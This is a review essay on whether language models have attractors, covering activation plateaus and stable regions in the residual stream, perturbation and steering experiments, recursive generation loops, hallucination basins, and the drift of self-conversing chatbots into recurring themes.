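Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) described *activation plateaus* in GPT-2, regions where a small disturbance hardly changes the later activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

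They took two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. Then they ran the model on the first prompt but replaced that activation with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. The result of each run was the distance

d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

where F stands for all the remaining layers, with the rest of the first prompt unchanged.

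One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". As α rose from 0 to 1, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly with α, so the pattern comes from training.

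Janiak and colleagues also mapped flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space, colouring each point by how closely the model's output from that point resembled its outputs from three real activations. The colours blended smoothly before training but formed solid patches with sharp borders afterwards. The researchers call these patches *stable regions*.

Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations probably lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its final value d(1), which hides how large the change was. A straight line could mean a small, steady change inside one region, or no regions at all, as in the untrained models. The undivided distances would distinguish these two cases.

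### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, with "a notable exception of Gemma". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models from different families. The exception therefore does not hold for every Gemma model, though the newer study's different kind of disturbance may also explain the change.

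Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that, in GPT-2 Large, each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Layer count may explain part of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. It cannot explain a difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28.

*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a plateau as the connected set of activations around a given activation whose outputs stay within a chosen distance r of that activation's output. Every continuous function has plateaus, including a network with random weights, because a small enough change in the input always changes the output by less than r. Plateaus are therefore informative only if they are larger or flatter than those in a suitable comparison.

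*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) compares real and artificial activations in GPT-2 Small. The researchers moved each activation towards a random point in small steps and counted the steps until the final activation had shifted by a fixed amount. Real activations had flatter surroundings than random points drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. The same was true when they were compared with artificial activations assembled from the features of a sparse autoencoder. So disturbances have less effect near activations that real text produces.

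The tolerance also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer towards directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she". They recorded how far they could rotate each activation before the activation at the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. They repeated this with mixtures of two concept directions.

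Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push that would reach the border of the plateau alone. The researchers fitted the border with the curve

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the curve is part of a circle, and a mixed push reaches the border at the same size as a push along either direction alone. A larger p makes the curve bulge outwards, so a mixed push has to be larger. The average p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. At 2.42, an equal mixture has to be about 6% larger than a push in a single direction. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models and faded as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

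We would expect this if plateaus filter out noise. On a widely held view called *superposition*, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. To compute reliably, later layers would have to ignore small disturbances while still responding to real features. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because this theory predicts them.

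Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus, which could reflect broad basins of attraction or come from later layers pushing activations back onto a manifold. One could tell these two apart by disturbing an activation both along a fitted manifold and off it. A pull towards the manifold would remove only the off-manifold part of the disturbance, whereas a pull towards a single point would also remove the part along the manifold.

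### Three causes of a flat response

A flat response can arise in at least three ways.

**Later layers shrink differences.** Suppose each layer turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³. Three such layers take 0.3 to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04, and take 0.7 to 0.78, then 0.88, then 0.96. Values near either end move closer to it, while values on opposite sides of 0.5 move apart. A plot of the final output against the input therefore has two flat stretches with a jump between them, and the jump gets sharper with every layer.

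**Attention brings in undisturbed context.** These experiments usually disturb only the last token, so attention can add the same information from the other tokens as before. Adding the same vector to a disturbed and an undisturbed activation makes their directions more similar, although the distance between them stays the same. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are 16 degrees apart. After normalisation, the next block would receive two similar inputs. The disturbance could also change what information attention brings in.

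If the state returns to an attractor, the flat stretch would be part of a basin, and the layers would carry every state in the basin to the same place.

Shinkle and Heimersheim separated the effects of MLP blocks and attention by freezing each in turn while interpolating between two prompts that differed only in the last token. To freeze attention, they replaced the attention block's output at every layer with its average over the whole interpolation. This output still carried information from the context but no longer changed with the disturbance. The plateaus hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs in the same way, the plateaus disappeared, even though attention could still draw new information from the context.

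So re-reading is not enough to produce plateaus in GPT-2 Large, and a changing response from attention is not necessary. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation, which counts against the idea that they depend on adding a shared vector and then rescaling. However, the researchers had adapted that version from a normalised model, and other parts may now do what normalisation did. The context could still matter by placing the activation where the MLP blocks respond weakly. Disturbing every token at once would test this.

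The evidence from GPT-2 Large favours the explanation that MLP blocks shrink disturbances. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the overall size of each MLP's Jacobian, which reflects how sensitive the MLP is to small changes in its input. This size was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the jump between them.

Individual layers can still stretch some disturbances. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured the most that individual layers of Pythia models can stretch a small disturbance. Training eventually made the layers more sensitive by this measure, but the whole forward pass stretched disturbances only moderately, because consecutive layers stretch in different directions. If one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each can double a disturbance but the pair leaves it unchanged. A model could also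 be sensitive in a few directions and insensitive in most others, so a flat response to one disturbance is weak evidence about the rest.

### Why a true attractor requires more

Shrinking differences bring two trajectories together, but an attractor also requires a place for them to settle. Suppose each layer moves a number halfway to a target. If the target is 10 in every layer, a number that starts at 0 goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and gets ever closer to 10 as more layers are added. This makes 10 an attractor, because each layer leaves 10 unchanged and moves other numbers towards it.

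Now suppose that three layers have the targets 10, −6 and 20. The starting values 0 and 8 become

| | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 5 | −0.5 | 9.75 |
| Disturbed | 8 | 9 | 1.5 | 10.75 |
| Gap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The gap halves at every layer, just as it would with a fixed target. A disturbance test would therefore show recovery, even though neither trajectory settles at a point. An ordinary transformer is more like this second case because each layer applies a different function. Its layers could move disturbed activations back towards the undisturbed path without sharing a resting point.

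A gap that shrinks through all 32 layers of a model might have grown in a 33rd, but the model has no more layers with which to test this. Researchers sometimes use Lyapunov exponents to describe growth across layers, but *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that these exponents describe long-run growth. For a forward pass, researchers can calculate only a finite-time version, which measures sensitivity over the model's layers and cannot establish where the state would eventually go.

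A stable output is even weaker evidence, because the disturbance may remain in the state. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example. Adding the same constant to every component of a token's vector doesn't change its model's answers, because layer normalisation subtracts the constant before each block. But the residual stream can carry the constant forward indefinitely, without the state ever returning to its undisturbed value.

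### Trajectories through the residual stream

Of the studies that follow whole paths through the layers, Fernando and Guitchounts's came closest to testing for an attractor. They found the two directions in which the activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary most across texts and layers, and laid a grid over the plane these directions define. Then they "teleported" the model's state to points on the grid at different layers and followed its path.

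After teleportation at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths tended to return towards the normal path. After teleportation at layer 0, they often ended far away, and the results at layer 31 were even more erratic. The failure at layer 31 is unsurprising because the last layer leaves almost no time to recover, but the failure at layer 0 is harder to reconcile with a basin that covers the whole plane.

Fernando and Guitchounts's experiment is therefore only a partial test of recovery. They used one prompt and plotted two coordinates out of 4,096, so two states that met in the plot could still have been far apart in the full space. Attention may also have restored information from other tokens, and freezing its output would help to rule that out. They describe the behaviour as "akin to a pseudo-attractor", which is about as much as the experiment supports. They also found that the steps between layers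 got longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. The steps would get shorter if the state were settling at a point, but some of the increase occurs because activations also grow with depth.

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined natural paths without disturbing them. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. The paths formed a tight bundle. When the researchers kept only the 256 directions, out of 1,024, in which the activations varied most after each layer, the error in the output probabilities was only about 10% of the typical difference between unrelated inputs. These directions rotated slowly from layer to layer, so the researchers describe the paths as lying on a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions.

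The paths in this study formed a bundle but did not converge. Sarfati and colleagues modelled each path as a shared pattern of rotation and stretching, plus an error that behaves like random noise. The variance of the noise was proportional to e^(0.18t), where t is the layer, so it grew by about 20% per layer. The clusters of activations also stretched as they moved through the layers. Random strings of tokens followed a nearby but distinguishable bundle, so text did not have to be meaningful to follow a similar route. The study supports using a low-dimensional path to summarize how activations move, but it did not test for an attractor.

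### A resting point for summary statistics

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found something more like a valley by tracking two numbers for each document. One measures how distinguishable the document's average activation is from those of other documents, relative to the variation among its own tokens. The other is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. If C is the covariance matrix of the tokens' activations, this second number is

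(tr C)² / tr(C²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It equals k if the variation is spread evenly over k directions.

On a chart of these two numbers, eight trained models from five families entered the same central region early in the forward pass and stayed there. Most of 156 runs with untrained weights drifted away, towards either nearly identical tokens or noise. Song and colleagues estimated the average movement at each position on the chart. Near the centre, the trained models moved inwards from every direction, while the untrained models moved inwards along one direction and outwards along another.

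The inward pull was weak. Deviations shrank by about 1.1% per layer (uncertainty range roughly 0.5% to 3%), a rate that would leave about 59% of a deviation after 48 layers. Random variation from layer to layer was also typically larger than the average movement.

Song and colleagues went further than naming an attractor by fitting an equation with a resting point, but they inferred the pull toward it from ordinary runs and did not perturb any activations. They also assumed that all layers follow the same equation and treated differences between layers as noise, so the fixed rule of motion comes from their assumption, and a real transformer has no such rule. A resting point on the chart is also not a resting point in activation space, because a document's activations can keep changing while both of its numbers on the chart stay constant. Two documents about different subjects can even have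 the same pair of numbers and completely different activations.

### Averages called attractors

In some studies, "attractor" means a cluster of activations. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, observed that prompts about the same subject have similar activations at certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, questions about *Harry Potter* form a cluster at layer 24, apart from questions about *Star Wars*. By default, they compute a concept's attractor as the average activation of its prompts at the chosen layer.

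They argue that the layers act like a *contraction*, a function that brings every pair of points closer together. To support this, they approximate the path from the start of the model to the cluster by repeating one function,

φ(v) = Mv + t

where M is a matrix and t is a vector. They require M to shrink all vectors. Any such function has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it brings every starting point there. With M = 0.5 and t = 3, for instance, the sequence from 0 is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. The attractor in the fitted function is therefore a consequence of the restriction on M. A good fit shows that a contraction can approximate the move from one set of points to another, but not that the model's layers would pull back a disturbed activation.

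The averages are useful in practice. Chytas and Singh subtracted the average activation for toxic text at layer 16 while Llama 2 7B rewrote toxic comments. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, though a measure of overlap with reference texts also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3. They motivate steering of this kind with the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x)

where f is the model's own motion and y is the target average. The second term adds a pull towards y, so success would not show that the model had one already. Ordinary linear steering could explain the same results. Chytas and Singh named the attractors and put them to use, but they did not test whether activations return to them.

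### Basins defined by output

The basins in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, December 2026) are sets of states that lead to similar outputs after the remaining layers, not basins of attraction in the strict sense.

Every transformer, trained or not, has basins of this kind, because all the possible states at a layer can be grouped by the token the model would finally rank highest. The useful questions are how large these basins are and when the model settles into one.

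To test for basins across layers, Nishikawa and colleagues removed attention's contribution from layer k onwards at every token except the final one in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. For two words in one sentence, they measured how much this changed the model's certainty about the next token at the final token's position. The changes were generally smaller when k was larger, which they interpret as a sign that the model had already selected a basin.

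Some decline is built into the method, however, because a larger k means removing fewer contributions, and removing none would change nothing. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of layers at different depths. The study also set no numerical threshold for an unchanged output, so it did not determine when any token entered its basin. It tested how much the output depends on later attention and called the result a "basin".

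In a separate test on two prompts, removing the MLP contributions from early layers onwards damaged the model's top prediction far more than removing attention did. This fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that plateaus depend on MLP blocks. But the test cannot show that MLP blocks pull activations back, because it removes part of the model instead of disturbing an activation and leaving the layers unchanged.

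### Models in which recovery has a clearer meaning

Looped transformers repeat the same function, so researchers can run a stricter test on them, often for more steps. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* describes such a test for models that compute Rule 30, a simple procedure for turning one row of bits into the next. The experimenters rotate each token's vector by a chosen angle at one repeat, without changing its mean or length. They then let the unmodified model run through repeat 60 and decode its answer at every step.

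After a disturbance, the model may return to a valid Rule 30 computation or settle into a different, stale pattern. Both outcomes could involve an attractor, so the test also has to check which one the model reaches. The experimenters separately measure the largest Lyapunov exponent along the model's own path. A negative exponent means that very small disturbances shrink on average, but larger ones may still push the model into another basin, so the rotations are still necessary.

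An ordinary language model repeats the same function only from one token to the next, and there Jaca and colleagues report signs of chaos.

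## Experiments on generated text: do conversations settle into attractors?

The term "attractor" fits text generation better than it fits a single forward pass, because a language model applies the same weights for every token it writes, often for thousands of steps. But the state includes all the text the model can see, and the random choice of each token adds noise.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, describes a model that works on its own output as

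Yₜ ~ P(· | Xₜ)

Xₜ₊₁ = N(Xₜ, Yₜ)

Here Xₜ is the model's input text at step t, and Yₜ is its output text, sampled from the probabilities P. N is the *update rule*, which builds the next input. It might append Yₜ to a transcript or keep only Yₜ. The model supplies only P, and whoever writes the software chooses N.

If N limits the length of the text, the number of possible states is finite, so a loop without randomness must eventually repeat a state and then cycle forever. This is true even of an untrained model, so a cycle is informative only if it is short or if many starting texts lead to it. Ko and Geiping note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) that the paraphrasing loop mentioned earlier has a cycle of only two versions.

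Random sampling, by contrast, gives every token some probability, however small, so a run can eventually leave any region of the state space. So a basin in sampled text can only be a region that runs take a long time to leave.

### Moving and staying moved

Kaplanski tested how easily inserted text can shift such a loop. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, continued its own text for 30 steps. Halfway through, a program inserted a passage from late in a different run. At each step, another model converted the last 4,000 characters into a vector, and Kaplanski sorted the vectors into 12 clusters.

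Even without an inserted passage, two runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time because of random sampling. Kaplanski calls this rate the *stochastic floor*. A disturbance's effect is the amount by which it raises the rate above this floor. The table gives results for 200 disturbed runs at each length.

| Length of inserted text | Ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run | Excess over the floor | Changed cluster at once and stayed in the new one |
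|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 80 tokens | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 tokens | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 tokens | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster as soon as the passage went in. By the last step, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to a third and only 13 had returned to the original one. If the clusters were basins, the displaced runs should have returned, but most did not. Undisturbed runs also move between clusters, so some of the 13 may have returned by chance.

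The other 131 runs did not change cluster at once, but this may not indicate resistance, because 400 tokens is only about 1,600 characters, less than half of the text that went into each vector. When Kaplanski computed the vectors from only the model's latest output, the share of runs that moved and stayed moved rose from 16% to 27%.

The amount of history mattered more. In the main experiment the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, so the inserted passage left the model's context after 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full history and used a looser measure, which counted any run that left its original cluster at once and was outside it at the end. With limited history, 56 of the 200 runs (28%) met this condition at 400 tokens. With the full history, about half did, and the share reached 75–80% at 1,500 tokens.

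Much of the apparent recovery in the first experiment therefore came from the update rule, which deleted the disturbance. A ball in a bowl, by contrast, rolls back because of the slope. With the full history, the passage stays in the text, so the exact state can never return.

The update rule can also make a loop look fragile. In some loops each output replaced all the earlier text, so an inserted passage became the entire state and appeared to move nearly every run. When Kaplanski let the model see the passage for one step without saving it as the next state, the share of runs it moved fell to between 12% and 32%.

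Other apparent basins depend on the clustering. At 400 tokens with limited memory, the share of runs that moved to a new cluster and stayed there was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four, and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters from the density of the data. With the full history, this share was 51% at 1,500 tokens but 32% at 2,000, which would suggest that a bigger push had less effect. The dip disappeared when Kaplanski used three clusters, and it shrank by 73% when the runs continued for another 50 steps.

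Kaplanski calls loops "attractor-like" if they pass a set of statistical checks, but does not claim that the model has attractors in the classical sense. The paper's landscapes plot density energy, not dynamic energy.

### Do wrong answers have deeper basins?

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* makes the more specific claim that a model starts hallucinating easily but recovers with difficulty. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, completed each of 61 prompts 20 times with random sampling. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes with Yangon.

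The main experiment swapped activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, just after the first new token. Each test changed one layer and consisted of 24 trials. At the most effective layer, an activation from a hallucinated run turned 87.5% of correct runs into hallucinations. An activation from a correct run corrected at most 33.3% of hallucinated runs. The averages over all 28 layers were 68.5% and 16.0%.

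When the model started again from the prompt without any swap, it answered correctly 10.4% of the time. Swapping in activations from correct runs of other prompts, or from other hallucinated runs, raised this only to 12.5%, so the 33.3% probably reflects something specific to the right answer. The paper reports no such controls for turning correct runs into hallucinations. Since correct answers were rare, many of the correct runs might have produced wrong answers after any interference, or after none.

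The results also varied a lot between repetitions. In three parts of the study, the swap at layer 20 just after the first token corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of hallucinated runs. The same swap in the opposite direction produced 58.3% in one part and the headline figure of 87.5% in another. That figure is the highest of 28 layers, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. The paper calls its best-layer results exploratory.

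Even a solid asymmetry would not show that there are two basins of unequal depth. There are usually more ways to be wrong than right, so damaging a correct run is more likely to produce an error than damaging a wrong run is to produce the correct answer. One could test for a basin by pushing a run slightly towards the other answer and checking whether it came back.

The paper also looked for basins in the prompt itself. A probe could predict how often the model would hallucinate on each prompt before the model had written anything, with a correlation of 0.776. But the probe was mainly detecting the type of question, since the correlation mostly vanished within a single category of prompt (−0.05 for prompts about invented things and −0.20 for those with a false premise).

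### Small nudges, different text

Jaca and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token. They shifted the embeddings of each prompt to a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005. A shift of this size is comparable to the rounding in the software's arithmetic.

In roughly 90% of cases, the shifted and unshifted runs produced identical text for a while. The difference between their activations persisted, and sometimes shrank. Once their tokens differed, the runs separated quickly.

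This is clear evidence of sensitivity, but weaker evidence of chaos in the strict sense, which requires tiny differences to grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues found jumps instead of smooth growth, and could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. A near-tie between two tokens is enough to cause a jump. If the top two tokens score 5.001 and 5.000, a very small change can reverse their order, and a long answer contains many chances for this to happen.

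Memory also affected these runs, in which Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With a very short window, the two runs diverged almost at once. With a medium window, they often never diverged, because the shifted prompt left the window while the two texts were still identical. With a long window, the prompt stayed in it and the runs diverged after a delay. As in Kaplanski's loops, a run could look stable because the model no longer had access to the disturbance.

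A system can be sensitive to small changes and still have basins. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but we can safely predict that London will be warmer in July than in January. Similarly, two runs could use different words while staying on the same topic or reaching the same answer. Dynamical systems theory calls this a *chaotic attractor*, which draws in nearby states and then keeps separating them from one another inside it. If a system has two basins, a tiny nudge near the border between them can decide which one a run enters. The prompt about Myanmar might be near such a border.

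The two papers do not contradict each other, but neither establishes that basins exist. Jaca and colleagues interpret the distances they measured as a sign that runs may stay for long periods in one "semantic basin" and occasionally jump to another. One could test this interpretation by checking how often runs that have separated still reach the same final answer.

### Chatbots that talk to themselves

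The best-known attractor in generated text appears in conversations between two copies of one model. Anthropic called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's testing. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols with few words. In an account reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, Anthropic says the pattern appeared without being intentionally trained for.

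It also reports that models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage, so reaching that last stage depended partly on a rule that kept the conversation going.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a small bias that repeated feedback amplifies. If each reply were 10% warmer than the one before, the warmth would grow about 17-fold in 30 turns. This would explain why conversations drift away from a neutral tone, but not where they stop or whether they would return to bliss after an interruption.

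Later measurements suggest that where a conversation ends up depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (about 50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is compatible with the earlier 90%, because a conversation can include spiritual themes while its main topic is something else.

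The pattern also appears in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), six models from six companies each talked to itself for 60 messages, and several converged on spiritual bliss. Similar training text could be the cause, and newer models may even have been trained on descriptions of the pattern.

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates. They had two copies of a model argue for and against a controversial statement for 20 turns, on each of 20 topics. After subtracting the average for each topic, they found that every model's replies started in a shared region of the embedding space and moved towards a region specific to that model. These regions stayed similar when the researchers repeated some of the debates or gave both copies a neutral role.

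Their numerical score is less convincing than their plots. For model A, the score is the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model B, divided by W_A, the average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separate basins. But if D is the distance between the two centres, ordinary algebra gives

score = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

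which is above 1 for any data. Two equally spread clouds that overlapped completely would score 2. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and four of them were below 2. Clouds with such scores can still be separate in a space of 384 dimensions, but the score does not establish that they are.

Ko and Geiping also paired different models. Each model tended to pull its partner towards its own region, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Because the partner's influence lasts for the whole conversation, this experiment measures how far a model moves, but not whether it returns once the influence ends.

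Evidence of return is scarcer. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, cites two findings by other researchers. Dongre and colleagues (2025) found that drift in long conversations levels off, and modelled it with a force that pulls the conversation back towards an equilibrium. McKenzie and colleagues (2026) altered activations to steer large models away from their task, and found that the models could recover while the steering was still active. The second result is closer to a test of return, but Kelly notes that the recovery might only mean that the task in the prompt regained its influence over the next token.

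### Can simple laws describe a complicated rule?

Some people have proposed a *semiotic physics*, which would treat the language model as a law of motion and the text as the thing that moves. Critics respond that running a physical law forward is informative because a simple law can produce complicated behavior. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, yet the orbits it produces can be extremely complicated. A language model's rule contains billions of weights, and the text it produces may be no more complicated than the rule. If most of the complexity is inside the forward pass, they argue, researchers should study that.

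The best reply is that a complicated rule can produce simple behaviour on a larger scale. We can predict that a cup of tea will cool without tracking its molecules. Similarly, topic and tone might follow simple laws even though individual tokens do not. A larger share of the work also happens between forward passes when a model reasons in a long chain of thought or exchanges messages with other models.

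Experiments can test whether such simple laws exist. Kaplanski tried to predict a run's final cluster from its position at step 10, using kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. When the model continued its own text, the predictions passed a preset threshold of 70% accuracy. When it played both user and assistant in a dialogue, only 34% of the predictions were right. On this evidence, a simple law is more plausible for a model that continues its own text than for conversation, where people use the metaphor most.

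### A proposed test of entry and exit

In the same 2026 paper, Kelly proposes an *asymmetry coefficient* for a mode of behaviour M, such as refusing or apologising:

A = R_out / R_in

R_in is the length of the shortest steering vector that moves the model into mode M within a fixed number of tokens, and R_out is the length of the shortest that moves it out. The model counts as being in M when a probe's score passes a threshold. Kelly compares the predictions of four explanations for why a model stays in a mode.

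| Explanation | Predicted A | How the model leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Each token simply depends on the text so far | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced some modes more than others | Above 1, but only for those modes | Smoothly, with more resistance |
| Text already written reinforces itself | Above 1 | Gradually |
| The mode is a basin | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | It resists small pushes, then leaves suddenly |

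Kelly proposes this but reports no measurements. The ratio alone could mislead, because it depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. Suppose the probe's score is usually 0.1 outside the mode and 0.9 inside it, and that steering changes the score in direct proportion to its strength. With a threshold of 0.3, entry requires a change of 0.2 and exit a change of 0.6, so A is 3 even though there is no basin. Kelly therefore relies on the whole pattern of results, especially whether exit is sudden.

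Kelly's strongest criterion is path dependence, which means that how hard a mode is to leave depends on the route into it, even if the present state is the same. This is hard to apply to a transformer. Two runs with the same text have the same activations, apart from rounding, unless earlier steering has altered stored values that the model still uses. If the texts differ, the states differ too, and the difference in text could explain the result. A researcher would have to show that the route still mattered after accounting for all the text the model could see.
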